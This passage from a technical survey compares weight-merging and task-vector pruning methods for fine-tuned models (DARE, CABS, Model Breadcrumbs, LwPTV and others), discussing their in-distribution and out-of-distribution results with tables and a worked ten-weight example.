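For single specialists, whether DARE or trimming works better varies with the size of the updates. Yu and colleagues found that DARE usually beat trimming on models with small updates, and that the gap widened as the drop rate rose. In *Activated Parameter Locating via Causal Intervention for Model Merging*, Kong, Zhang and Wang (2024) found the same on specialists fine-tuned from Llama-2-chat 7B, where DARE continued to perform well until it dropped about 95% of the updates. Trimming did better than DARE on the model with large updates that Deng and colleagues tested.

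The comparison partly depends on rescaling. Yu and colleagues also tried dividing trimmed updates by 1 − p, as DARE does, and at p = 0.7 this cut a 7B mathematics model's GSM8K score from 46.7% to 0.4%. That factor is too large for a trimmed vector. In the ten-weight example, A's three largest updates make up 92% of its squared length, so restoring the original length would raise 0.90 only to 0.94, while dividing by 0.3 would raise it to 3.0. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *CABS* that rescaled trimmed vectors did about as well as DARE on the text encoder RoBERTa.

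No method consistently produces the best merged models. The table combines results from Yang and colleagues with later ones from *CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). All the merges use task arithmetic after the dropping step, and the scores are averages over either the merged tasks or a set of leaderboard benchmarks.

| Merge | Nothing dropped | Trimming | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2 tasks | 80.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
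| RoBERTa, 4 tasks | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| RoBERTa, 6 tasks | 66.6 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-2, 2 tasks | 76.5 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-2, 6 tasks | 66.3 | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 75% dropped | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 90% dropped | 76.0 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 44.2 | 42.8 |

Random dropping and trimming each do better in four rows of the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that random dropping suits encoders like RoBERTa and trimming suits text generators like GPT-2, based on the four-task RoBERTa merge and the two-task GPT-2 merge. In their six-task merges, however, trimming does better on RoBERTa and random dropping does better on GPT-2.

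Many of these gaps are also so small that a different choice of merging coefficients could reverse them. Yang and colleagues searched for coefficients in steps of 0.1 in the two-task RoBERTa merge, and DARE scored 80.6 against 79.4 for task arithmetic. When they excluded one especially favourable pair of coefficients from DARE's search, its score fell to 78.6.

### Giving each specialist its own weights (CABS)

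Yang and colleagues gave two reasons why trimming sometimes performs worse than dropping updates at random. First, trimmed task vectors overlap. When they trimmed 75% of the updates from two Mistral-7B specialists, 71% of the positions kept in one were also kept in the other, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Second, the surviving updates cluster in some regions of the weight matrices, and the merging coefficient then amplifies those regions.

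Their method, CABS (conflict-aware and balanced sparsification), deals with both:

1. Divide the first specialist's updates into blocks of m consecutive weights and keep the n largest in each block. This is called n:m pruning.
2. Exclude the positions just kept, and prune the second specialist's remaining updates in the same way.
3. Continue through the other specialists. If they keep too many updates to avoid overlap, minimise it.
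4. Multiply each sparsified vector by its own merging coefficient and add them all to the base model.

In the ten-weight example, suppose CABS keeps two updates in each block of five. If it starts with A, it keeps A's updates at weights 1, 2, 7 and 8, then B's at weights 3, 5, 6 and 9. B loses its extreme update of −0.80 at weight 8 because that position is already taken by A's update of −0.12. Starting with B would preserve both vectors' extreme updates (the largest tenth of each). CABS has no specific rule for extreme updates, so whether it keeps them can depend on the order.

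On real models, the order made little difference to the average score. Four orders of a four-task RoBERTa merge averaged between 81.6% and 81.7%, although scores on individual tasks varied by up to 1.6 points.

| Model | Mistral-7B, six benchmarks | RoBERTa, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 75.7 and 75.9 | 87.4, each on its own task |
| Task arithmetic | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| TIES | 75.9 | 77.4 |
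| CABS | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| CABS+ | 76.7 | 82.5 |

The Mistral merge beats both specialists, but by less than a point, and both were already all-round models with similar scores. The RoBERTa specialists had separate skills, and the CABS merge scores almost six points lower than using each specialist on its own task. With six RoBERTa tasks, the gap grows to 14 points.

The evidence that overlap itself harms merging is mixed. Yang and colleagues varied the overlap between randomly pruned RoBERTa vectors, and less overlap generally gave better merges. On Mistral, however, n:m pruning alone scored 76.2 with 59% overlap, and removing all overlap without n:m pruning gave the same score. When Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate during fine-tuning, overlap fell from 85% to 32%, but merged accuracy peaked at 45% overlap. When they varied the length of training, the best merge had the highest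 overlap. The earlier experiment that trained a different eighth of the weights for each image specialist also showed that separate weights don't guarantee separate functions.

### Searching for better coefficients (CABS+)

CABS needs one merging coefficient per specialist, so its grid search becomes impractical as the number of specialists grows. Trying 20 values for each of six specialists would take 64 million evaluations. Liu and colleagues kept the pruning and replaced the grid with an evolutionary search. In each round, the search samples six sets of coefficients between 0.1 and 2, measures the merged model's loss on every task, and moves the next round's samples toward the best three. It stops after at most 50 rounds, or 300 evaluations.

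The scoring rule discourages improving one task while making another worse. It compares each task's loss with that task's loss when all coefficients are 1, and weights a relative increase 100 times as heavily as an equal decrease.

On Mistral, CABS+ scored 0.2 points higher than CABS and just below WUDI-Merging (76.8), which optimises the merged vector layer by layer to limit interference. With six tasks on the image model CLIP ViT-B/32, CABS+ scored 82.5% and CABS scored 81.1%.

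The difference was largest on two Qwen2.5-7B specialists, which scored 44.3 and 43.2 across six harder leaderboard benchmarks. The original CABS scored 42.7 or 42.2, depending on the order, below both specialists. CABS+ scored 45.1 with either order. The earlier paper merged the same two specialists with CABS and reported small gains over both, so CABS seems sensitive to how its coefficients are tuned. Changing only the coefficients raised the score by 2.4 to 2.9 points, a larger difference than switching between trimming and DARE made in most of the merges above.

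### Tests on held-out data

Most of this evidence is about the merged tasks. Yadav and colleagues point out that the DARE paper tested its merges in-distribution. But Yu and colleagues also submitted two 7B merges to a public leaderboard of general benchmarks, where the better one scored 75.5 against 75.3 for its best source model. Deng and colleagues tested single specialists on their own tasks, and DELLA's main comparison uses benchmarks that match its specialists' skills. The CABS+ results cover merged tasks and leaderboards, with no separate test of distribution shift.

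Kong and colleagues tested DARE on held-out tasks, using Llama-2-chat 7B specialists merged by the LM-Cocktail method. On the MMLU exams, the merge averaged 48.6% with DARE and 48.2% without dropping, while the base model averaged 45.9%. Their own method, which drops fewer updates from the parts of a specialist that matter more, reached 48.9%. It estimates how much each part matters by replacing its weights with the base model's. Merging clearly improved on the base model, but DARE added only 0.4 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the score without dropping comes from the earlier LM-Cocktail experiments, which merged nine specialists, while Kong and colleagues list six.

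The CABS paper contains a harder test in an appendix. Yang and colleagues took their Mistral merges, kept the coefficients they had chosen for the English benchmarks, and tested them on two Korean tasks, one on plausible causes and effects and one on yes-or-no questions. The averages of the two scores are:

| Model | Korean tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 |
| Weaker specialist | 72.6 |
| Stronger specialist | 73.4 |
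| Task arithmetic | 69.1 |
| Trimming | 68.8 |
| TIES | 68.9 |
| DARE | 70.4 |
| CABS | 72.2 |

Yang and colleagues report an average over these two tasks and the six English benchmarks, and CABS narrowly beats the better specialist on it, 75.4 to 75.3. On the Korean tasks alone, every merge scored lower than either specialist. Scores fell less with CABS and DARE than with plain task arithmetic, and slightly more with trimming.

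## Removing the largest updates as well as the smallest (Model Breadcrumbs)

*Model Breadcrumbs* (Davari and Belilovsky, 2023) removes a fine-tuned model's largest and smallest updates and keeps those in between. It treats the largest as outliers that can damage a merged model and the smallest as negligible. By contrast, TIES keeps the largest updates, and DARE drops updates at random regardless of size.

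### How the method works

1. Rank each task vector's updates by absolute size within each layer.
2. Set the smallest updates in the layer to zero, up to percentile β.
3. Set the largest to zero as well, from percentile γ upward.
4. Add up what remains of the K task vectors, multiply the total by the merging coefficient λ, and add it to the base model.

In symbols,

θ_merged = θ_base + λ (m₁ ⊙ τ₁ + … + m_K ⊙ τ_K)

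where each mask m has a 1 for every update to keep and a 0 for the rest. For the CLIP image model ViT-B/32, the best settings were β = 90 and γ = 99. Each layer then loses its smallest 90% of updates and its largest 1%, and keeps 9%. The best settings for two larger CLIP models were similar (90 and 99.2 for ViT-B/16, 85 and 99 for ViT-L/14).

TIES ranks all of a model's updates together. Davari and Belilovsky rank them within each layer and remove the same share from each, because a single cut-off for small updates tends to remove mostly early-layer updates. This may not be an advantage on unfamiliar data, though. LiNeS protected CLIP's accuracy on held-out tasks by shrinking early-layer updates the most, and a model-wide cut-off does something similar by accident.

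The worked example has only ten weights, too few to remove 1% of them, so it removes the largest 10% and the smallest 50% of each vector, with λ = 1.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, masked | 0 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, masked | 0 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breadcrumbs | 0 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
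| TIES | 0.90 | 0.29 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods differ most at weights 1 and 8, where TIES applies the extreme updates in full and Breadcrumbs leaves those weights at their base values. Breadcrumbs has no sign election, so the opposing updates at weights 3 and 7 still nearly cancel. It also adds updates where TIES averages them, so weight 2 overshoots as it does in the full sum.

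If both specialists' losses have a curvature of 1 at every weight, this merge does about as badly as the untouched base model, raising the combined loss by 0.99 compared with 0.98. TIES raises it by 0.95 and the plain average by 0.49. Removing an extreme update helps when the specialist it came from performs about as well without it and the other specialist performs much worse with it. Suppose A's loss is flat at weight 1 and B's is flat at weight 8, with a curvature of 1 everywhere else. Breadcrumbs then raises the combined loss by only 0.26, while TIES still raises it by 0.95 and the full sum by 0.97.

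A fine-tuned model could plausibly change most in weights where its own loss is nearly flat. Adam-family optimisers, commonly used for fine-tuning, divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. How often this produces the largest updates would have to be measured.

### Results on image models

Davari and Belilovsky fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image tasks from the original task arithmetic work, which include recognising cars, textures, traffic signs, satellite pictures and digits. They scored the merged models by normalised accuracy.

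With all eight ViT-B/32 specialists merged, Breadcrumbs reached 83.4% and task arithmetic 77.7%. Fisher merging, which averages the specialists' parameters weighted by their estimated importance, reached 75.1%. Across merges of every possible subset of the eight specialists, Breadcrumbs' lead over task arithmetic grew with the number of tasks. In an appendix comparison on the same subsets, with both methods tuned for each number of tasks, Breadcrumbs also beat TIES throughout, and by more as tasks were added. On ViT-L/14, the eight-task Breadcrumbs merge reached 91.5%.

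The method's settings also carried over well to new tasks. On ViT-B/32, the settings that worked best for three tasks were still the best for eight. On ViT-L/14, the settings chosen on a single task never needed changing. Task arithmetic's accuracy, by contrast, could fall sharply when its coefficient stayed fixed as tasks were added.

In a longer test, Davari and Belilovsky split ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes each. They tuned Breadcrumbs and task arithmetic on ten of these tasks with ViT-L/14, then kept adding fine-tuned models to the merge without retuning. Breadcrumbs still performed much better than task arithmetic.

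Part of this stability may come from masking, which slows the growth of the merged update as tasks are added. For K task vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine similarity c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. In the eight-task experiments, most pairs had a cosine of 0.03 to 0.05 before masking and 0.01 to 0.02 afterwards. If the 200 ImageNet specialists had similar cosines, going from 10 tasks to 200 would make the sum about 11 times as long at c = 0.04, but only about 7 times as long at c = 0.01. Lowering task arithmetic's coefficient as tasks are added would also slow this growth and needs no validation data, so it would be a fairer comparison than a fixed coefficient.

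### Results on language models

In their language experiments, Davari and Belilovsky tested whether other people's models could improve a fine-tuned model at its own task. They fine-tuned T5-base separately on four tasks and added the masked task vectors of six public T5-base models to each resulting model. The public models had been trained on data such as film reviews, reading comprehension and news summaries. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.7.

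| Model | MRPC (paraphrases) | RTE (entailment) | CoLA (grammar) | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.8 | 52.7 | 8.3 | 92.7 |
| Specialist | 87.9 | 76.2 | 51.6 | 93.3 |
| With six task vectors added | 88.6 | 76.4 | 52.1 | 93.5 |
| With six masked vectors added | 90.0 | 77.5 | 53.2 | 94.4 |

Masking added about a point on each of the four tasks over plain task arithmetic. Each gain is only about two standard errors, but all four tasks improved. This is an easy test of the idea, because the mask removes extreme updates only from the added models, and the specialist's own can remain.

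The method has held up reasonably well on a newer language model. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* used it as a baseline for merging Llama 3.1 adapters that extract information from text, such as names and the relations between them. The scores are F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracts.

| Dataset | Task arithmetic | TIES | Breadcrumbs |
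|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-Movie | 47.7 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| TweetNER7 | 36.3 | 43.0 | 37.5 |
| New York Times | 65.0 | 81.2 | 61.0 |
| CoNLL04 | 37.6 | 31.1 | 40.2 |
| FindVehicle | 58.1 | 49.0 | 66.0 |
| FabNER | 60.3 | 29.4 | 63.0 |
| Average | 50.9 | 47.4 | 52.7 |

Breadcrumbs has the highest average of the three, but TIES scores higher on half the datasets, one of them by 20 points. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether a given adapter needs its largest updates. All three methods score far below the separate specialists, which average 78.4. On GLUE, a standard set of sentence-understanding tasks, Breadcrumbs was the strongest of the methods that merge weights directly.

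### No test of out-of-distribution accuracy

None of these experiments reports accuracy on shifted inputs, on held-out tasks alone, or on the base model's general abilities. The 200-task test evaluates each merge on the tasks added so far, and the language tests use the specialists' own tasks.

One plot for the 256 subsets of image tasks comes closest to a held-out test, because it shows each merge's average score across all eight tasks, including those left out of the merge. With one specialist, seven of the eight tasks are held out. But the average combines merged and held-out tasks, so a gain on one kind can hide a loss on the other. Breadcrumbs' lead is also smallest when few tasks have been merged, which is when held-out tasks make up the largest share of the average.

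A short search found no study that removes or clips the largest updates of a language model and then tests the result on any of the three kinds of OOD data. The case for robustness therefore rests on in-distribution results and arguments about what the largest updates do.

### What each tail contributes

Davari and Belilovsky also tested the two cuts separately on the eight ViT-B/32 specialists. They ran a grid search for each version, and the table gives the best normalised accuracy each reached. The last row is a separate baseline that removes updates at random.

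| Updates removed | Normalised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Largest and smallest | 83.35 |
| Smallest only | 81.31 |
| None (task arithmetic) | 77.66 |
| Largest only | 75.35 |
| Random | 74.00 |

Removing the smallest updates accounts for 3.7 of the 5.7 points gained. Removing the largest updates as well adds the other 2.0 points, but removing only the largest lowers performance by 2.3 points. This suggests that the largest updates are not simply harmful outliers, since removing them would then help in both cases.

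Removing the largest updates takes away a larger share of a trimmed vector than of a full one. If a layer's updates follow a bell curve around zero, the largest 1% account for about 8% of the squared length of that layer's task vector. After the smallest 90% are removed, those same updates make up a tenth of what remains and account for 19% of the remaining squared length. They might therefore dominate a trimmed vector more than a full one, which could explain why removing them matters more after trimming. It doesn't explain why removing them from a full vector does harm.

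The 2.0-point average gain may also partly reflect extra tuning. The full method has three settings to tune, while removing only the smallest updates has two, so the full method gets more tries at a good score. The gain is probably not just luck, since the test sets contain between 1,880 and 26,032 images, but it comes from one model size and one group of tasks.

The paper explains the gains by saying that masking makes the task vectors more nearly perpendicular, which could reduce interference. Cosine similarity did fall, for example from 0.16 to 0.08 between the two digit specialists. But two independent random masks that each drop 90% of the updates would cut the cosine further, to about a tenth of its original value, and random removal gave the worst merge in the table. So a lower cosine can't be the main reason that Breadcrumbs works.

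### The rival explanation: a shorter update

Removing the largest updates also moves the merged model closer to the base, so higher accuracy on shifted data would not necessarily mean that those updates were harmful. WiSE-FT gained 8.3 points on shifted images for a large CLIP model by halving every update, without singling out harmful ones.

In the ten-weight example, the two effects are hard to tell apart. A's largest update accounts for 78% of its squared length and B's for 70%, so removing only these updates cuts each vector to about half its length. With both tails removed, the merged change has a length of 0.71, compared with 1.40 for the full sum. Plain averaging, which halves the full sum, gives almost the same length, 0.70.

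In the favourable case above, each specialist's loss was flat at its own extreme update. The full sum raised the combined loss by 0.97, Breadcrumbs by 0.26, and the plain average, which shortens the change without selecting updates to remove, by 0.30. Nearly all of Breadcrumbs' improvement over the full sum therefore comes from making a shorter change, and choosing which updates to remove adds very little.

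The example exaggerates the problem because one update is a tenth of its vector. In a layer with bell-shaped updates, removing the largest 1% after the smallest 90% shortens the remaining vector by only 10%. The reduction is about 15% if the sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has more very large values. But the whole Breadcrumbs mask leaves a vector only 60% as long as the original in the bell-shaped case and 66% in the exponential case. Comparing Breadcrumbs with task arithmetic at the same coefficient would therefore confuse the effect of choosing different updates with the effect of staying much closer to the base model.

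The grid search largely addresses this objection for the in-distribution results. A smaller coefficient would also have kept task arithmetic closer to the base model, but its best setting still scored 5.7 points lower. Davari and Belilovsky also report that lower coefficients work better as more small updates are removed. If only length mattered, a shorter vector should work with a higher coefficient. However, their plot covers removing 5 to 50% of the updates, while the main results come from removing 90%.

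Out-of-distribution accuracy is different because nobody would tune the coefficient for it. When two methods are tuned for the specialists' own tasks, their merged models can end up at different distances from the base model, and the closer one may do better on unfamiliar data simply because it is closer.

Wang and colleagues found that rescaling the updates to CLIP's layers with LiNeS affects OOD accuracy, even though it removes none of them. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) merged fine-tuned robot controllers with their base model, and success on three kinds of shifted input varied with the merging coefficient. Each controller has a vision part, a language model and a part that produces actions. Merging only the language model worked about as well as merging all three. In language-model merges, Hitit and colleagues found that Model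 Stock stays close to the base model in both weights and scores.

Distance is not the whole explanation either. In *Task Alignment*, de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026) merged image encoders fine-tuned for segmentation, depth estimation and recovering the 3D shape of human bodies. Every method did best on the pair of tasks with the shortest and most similar task vectors, and did worse when the merge included the body-shape model, whose vector was much longer. The longer vector may have caused the drop, but the body-shape task also differs most from the others. Rescaling every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging did not give promising results.

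### Controls that would separate the two effects

A fair test would compare Breadcrumbs with other edits that leave the task vector the same length as Breadcrumbs does. The table shows three such controls, each starting from A's vector with the smallest half of its entries removed.

| Version of A's vector | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 7 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
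| Smallest half removed | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Breadcrumbs | 0 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Smaller coefficient (× 0.46) | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Clipped at 0.30, then × 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| One random update removed, then × 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

A smaller coefficient shrinks every surviving update by the same factor. If it matches Breadcrumbs on out-of-distribution data, the gain from Breadcrumbs came from being closer to the base model.

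**Clipping** caps the largest updates at the size of the largest one that Breadcrumbs keeps. If clipping works as well as removing them, these updates were too large but still pointed in a useful direction. Like removal, clipping shortens the task vector, so it needs its own rescaling.

Random removal deletes the same number of updates as the top cut, but picks them at random from the remaining updates. If it works as well as the top cut, the benefit comes from having fewer updates, whatever their size. A single draw may delete the extreme update by chance, with a probability of one in five here, so the test needs many draws.

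The random baseline in the ablation doesn't settle this, because Davari and Belilovsky don't say they matched the length of its task vector to that of theirs. A random mask that drops 90% of the updates leaves about a tenth of the squared length, while their mask leaves about 35% if the updates follow a bell curve. Scaling up the randomly kept updates to close that gap brings back the noise that makes DARE fail when updates are large. Randomly removing only as many updates as the top cut does, as in the table, avoids most of this noise.

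The length of each specialist's vector needs to be matched separately, because longer vectors have more influence on the direction of the merge. *DisTaC* (2025) gives a formula for this effect. If two task vectors are perpendicular and one is δ times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer vector and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter. At δ = 0.5, those are 0.89 and 0.45, so the sum points mostly along the longer vector. In the worked example, A's vector is longer than B's before masking but shorter afterwards. A control that matched only the length of the final sum could therefore be closer to a different specialist than the masked merge is.

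It would also help to sweep the coefficient for every version and plot OOD accuracy against accuracy on the specialists' own tasks, as Wortsman and colleagues did for WiSE-FT. A method that only moves the model toward the base would fall on the same curve as plain shrinking, while one that removes harmful updates should give higher OOD accuracy at the same accuracy on the specialists' tasks.

### Clipping instead of removing

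Clipping is worth testing both as a method and as a control. The harm that one specialist's update does to another grows with the square of the update's size, so a partial cut removes most of the harm. At weight 8 in the worked example, with a curvature of 1, Breadcrumbs returns the weight to its base value and raises the two specialists' combined loss by 0.33. TIES applies B's full update of −0.80 and raises the combined loss by 0.23. Clipping B's update to −0.35, the size of its next-largest update, raises it by 0.13.

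The closest experimental evidence comes from single language models. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) examines BitDelta, a compression method that keeps the sign of every update and replaces every size with the average. In A's vector, every nonzero update would become 0.20 or −0.20, including the 0.90. Using the true average size gave results on tests of mathematics, truthfulness and code that were nearly the best possible for this kind of compression.

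BitDelta's tests suggest that a language model can work without the exact sizes of its largest updates, as long as their signs are kept. The sizes carry some information, though, because grouping the updates by size and giving each group its own average improved the results. These tests didn't involve merging, and BitDelta also enlarges small updates, which clipping doesn't do.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) also takes a middle course in combining language models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. It keeps updates more than three standard deviations above the mean, which it treats as carriers of task knowledge, but gives a model less weight in the merge the more of its change lies in these outliers. It labels changes more than three standard deviations below the mean as sources of interference. It is hard to see why direction alone would separate useful changes from harmful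 ones, since a specialist model may need to lower a weight as much as raise one.

### The case for keeping the largest updates

Breadcrumbs and TIES both discard most of the small updates, and Breadcrumbs keeps most of the largest 10% in each layer. The methods differ only on roughly the top 1%. Evidence that a fine-tuned skill depends on large updates usually concerns the top 5, 10 or 20%, so it supports both methods unless it tests the very largest updates separately.

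This applies to the results from an evolved pruning method by the team behind PCB-Merging. Du, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Parameter Search for Slimmer Fine-Tuned Models and Better Transfer*, let a search decide how much updates of each size should count:

1. Rank a task vector's updates by size and divide them into bands.
2. Give each band a multiplier, starting at 1.
3. Try many sets of multipliers, score each on calibration data, and sample new sets near the best ones.
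4. Apply the best multipliers and keep only the largest 5 to 10% of the adjusted updates.

Model Breadcrumbs merges specialists by taking a weighted average of their pruned vectors, with the weights chosen by the same kind of search. It consistently outperformed TIES on the specialists' own tasks.

| Merge | TIES (%) | Evolved pruning (%) | Specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 7 language tasks | 73.6 | 75.7 | 83.1 |
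| T5-large, 7 language tasks | 80.3 | 82.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama-2 7B, 3 specialists | 34.2 | 35.3 | 40.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 73.6 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 image tasks | 86.0 | 87.6 | 94.2 |

On ViT-B/32, keeping 5% of the updates worked best, and keeping 30% lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.1%. These merges depend mostly on the large updates. But treating updates differently by size explains only part of the gain over TIES. With a single band, which can't treat large and small updates differently, the method already scored 74.8%, and eight bands added 1.7 points. Some of the gain must come from the search, which uses validation data and typically takes a few hours.

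The bands are also too wide to show whether only the very largest updates are harmful. With eight equal bands, the top one contains 12.5% of the updates, so the search has to give the top 1% the same multiplier as the next 11.5%. Giving the top 1% a separate band would test Breadcrumbs directly.

Du and colleagues also measured the effect of pruning on general abilities, though in single models. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images, on either Flickr30k (describing photographs) or OKVQA (answering questions about pictures using outside knowledge). They then pruned 90% of each task vector and tested the model on its new task and on eight benchmarks of abilities it had before fine-tuning. The table shows the average over those eight benchmarks and the score on the new task.

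| Model | Eight earlier benchmarks | Flickr30k | Eight earlier benchmarks | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.0 | 18.6 | 66.0 | 0.1 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 54.7 | 77.1 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Largest 10%, evolved | 60.7 | 76.2 | 65.4 | 38.4 |
| DARE, 10% kept | 64.4 | 25.6 | 65.5 | 0.8 |

Keeping only the largest tenth of the updates preserved nearly all of the captioning skill and recovered about half of the lost general ability. On OKVQA, it preserved 83% of the new skill and recovered almost all of the lost general ability. This suggests that the largest updates were not the main cause of the damage, since keeping them should then have left most of it.

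This is good evidence against the idea that large updates as a group harm general abilities, but it has the same confound as Breadcrumbs. Removing the small updates also shortens the vector, by about a third if the updates are normally distributed. The DARE row isn't a matched control. Its scores are close to the base model's on everything, which suggests that the surviving updates may not have been scaled up. If they weren't, its vector would be only about half as long as the one that keeps the largest tenth.

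Distance from the base model may be a misleading measure of damage, judging by language models trained with a different method. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with evolution strategies, which make many randomly perturbed copies of a model, score their answers, and move the weights toward the perturbations that did well. With N copies, the averaged step includes random movement of about 1/√N of a perturbation at every weight, even those that don't affect the task.

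The trained models moved a long way from the base, but much of that movement barely affected their behaviour. The gains came from a small set of larger updates, and zeroing the small updates left scores on the target task stable. With suitable training settings, the models also largely kept their held-out abilities. Ba and colleagues attribute earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

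Two task vectors of equal length can change a model's outputs by very different amounts, so a length-matched control could still be unfair. Measuring how much each version changes the outputs on general text would help check this. It would also show whether the largest 1% of updates change those outputs more than their share of the vector's length predicts.

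## Pruning whole layers, heads or neurons to protect out-of-distribution accuracy

The pruning methods described so far select individual updates, and most of their tests used the specialists' own tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to protect accuracy on held-out tasks by resetting whole layers of the merged model to their base values. A later method does the same with attention heads and single neurons.

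### Restoring layers that every task can spare (LwPTV)

LwPTV, short for layer-wise pruning of task vectors, needs only the weights:

1. Average the K task vectors.
2. Score each layer of each specialist by its mean absolute distance from that average.
3. For each specialist, mark the 70% of layers with the lowest scores.
4. Restore a layer to its base values only if it is marked for every specialist. In all other layers, keep every specialist's updates.
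5. Merge what remains with any method based on task vectors.

In symbols, the score of layer ℓ for specialist k is

s_k(ℓ) = mean over the weights in ℓ of | τ_k − (τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K |

An invented example with three specialists and four layers of one weight each shows what this selects.

| Layer | A | B | C | Average | Scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0, 0, 0 |
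| 2 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.08 |

If each specialist keeps only its highest-scoring layer, A and C keep layer 3 and B keeps layer 4, so the merge restores layers 1 and 2. Because of step 4, the merge removes only half the layers, although each specialist alone would have dropped three quarters. Something similar happens in practice with the CLIP image model ViT-B/32. The storage needed for its merged change falls from 433 to 227 megabytes, so about half the weights still differ from the base model.

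A layer can score low because fine-tuning barely changed it, like layer 2, or because all the specialists changed it in the same way, like layer 1. Removing layer 1 is surprising, because when several models share one task, the change they have in common is the part worth keeping, and Consensus Merging keeps weights that at least two tasks need. Zhang and colleagues argue that a change common to different tasks can't contain what is specific to any of them, but all the tasks could still need it.

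Whatever the cut-off, LwPTV keeps the largest updates in every layer it retains. It doesn't target extreme updates, so good results from LwPTV are not evidence for removing outliers the way Breadcrumbs does.

The theoretical support comes from a very simple model, a one-layer Transformer with one attention head that sorts inputs into two classes. In each task, the label depends on which of two opposite patterns appears more often in the input. Zhang and colleagues show that, with high probability, some neurons learn the pattern for one task but not for another. Neurons that learned the pattern are then farther from the average task vector than those that did not, by a factor of order √K. A low score therefore suggests that a neuron learned nothing specific to its task.

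This argument is about neurons, and a one-layer model can't show that whole layers differ in the same way. The proof also has the average task vector shrinking as 1/√K, which fits tasks that have little in common. The proof doesn't cover OOD data, so the idea that restored layers bring back general abilities rests on the experiments.

### Results on held-out image tasks

Zhang and colleagues merged eight CLIP specialists at three model sizes and tested them on the thirteen held-out datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on the specialists' own tasks, then on the held-out datasets.

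| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.0 / 61.5 | 64.5 / 66.4 | 70.9 / 67.8 |
| Specialists | 90.5 / 49.7 | 94.2 / 64.3 | 94.3 / 65.6 |
| Plain average | 65.8 / 61.3 | 79.6 / 67.7 | 85.2 / 68.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.1 / 51.3 | 84.5 / 66.3 | 88.4 / 67.0 |
| Task arithmetic with LwPTV | 72.8 / 60.9 | 85.6 / 67.9 | 89.4 / 68.6 |
| TIES | 72.9 / 58.0 | 86.0 / 66.7 | 88.0 / 67.4 |
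| TIES with LwPTV | 72.7 / 61.3 | 86.9 / 67.7 | 89.8 / 68.3 |
| PCB-Merging | 75.8 / 53.2 | 87.6 / 66.0 | 90.5 / 66.6 |
| PCB-Merging with LwPTV | 77.3 / 59.7 | 88.1 / 67.5 | 91.4 / 68.0 |

On ViT-B/32, LwPTV recovers almost all of the held-out accuracy that task arithmetic loses, and it also improves accuracy on the merged tasks. The gains are much smaller on the larger models, where fine-tuning did less damage. TIES alone is also more accurate than task arithmetic on held-out tasks, but it beats the base model only on ViT-L/14, by 0.3 points.

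Every merge in the table beats the average specialist on the held-out datasets, which favours merging over deploying a specialist picked at random, though the best of the eight could do better than their average. A single specialist can also recover held-out accuracy without merging. LiNeS, which shrinks the updates to early layers more than those to later layers, brought CLIP specialists almost back to the base model's level on held-out tasks. The clearer advantage of merging is that one model handles eight tasks reasonably well.

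None of the ViT-B/32 merges in the table beats the base model's out-of-distribution accuracy. Several ViT-L/14 merges do, but the plain average already reaches 67.7%, and LwPTV combined with task arithmetic is only 0.2 points higher. LwPTV's larger gain over the plain average is on the merged tasks, where it scores six points higher.

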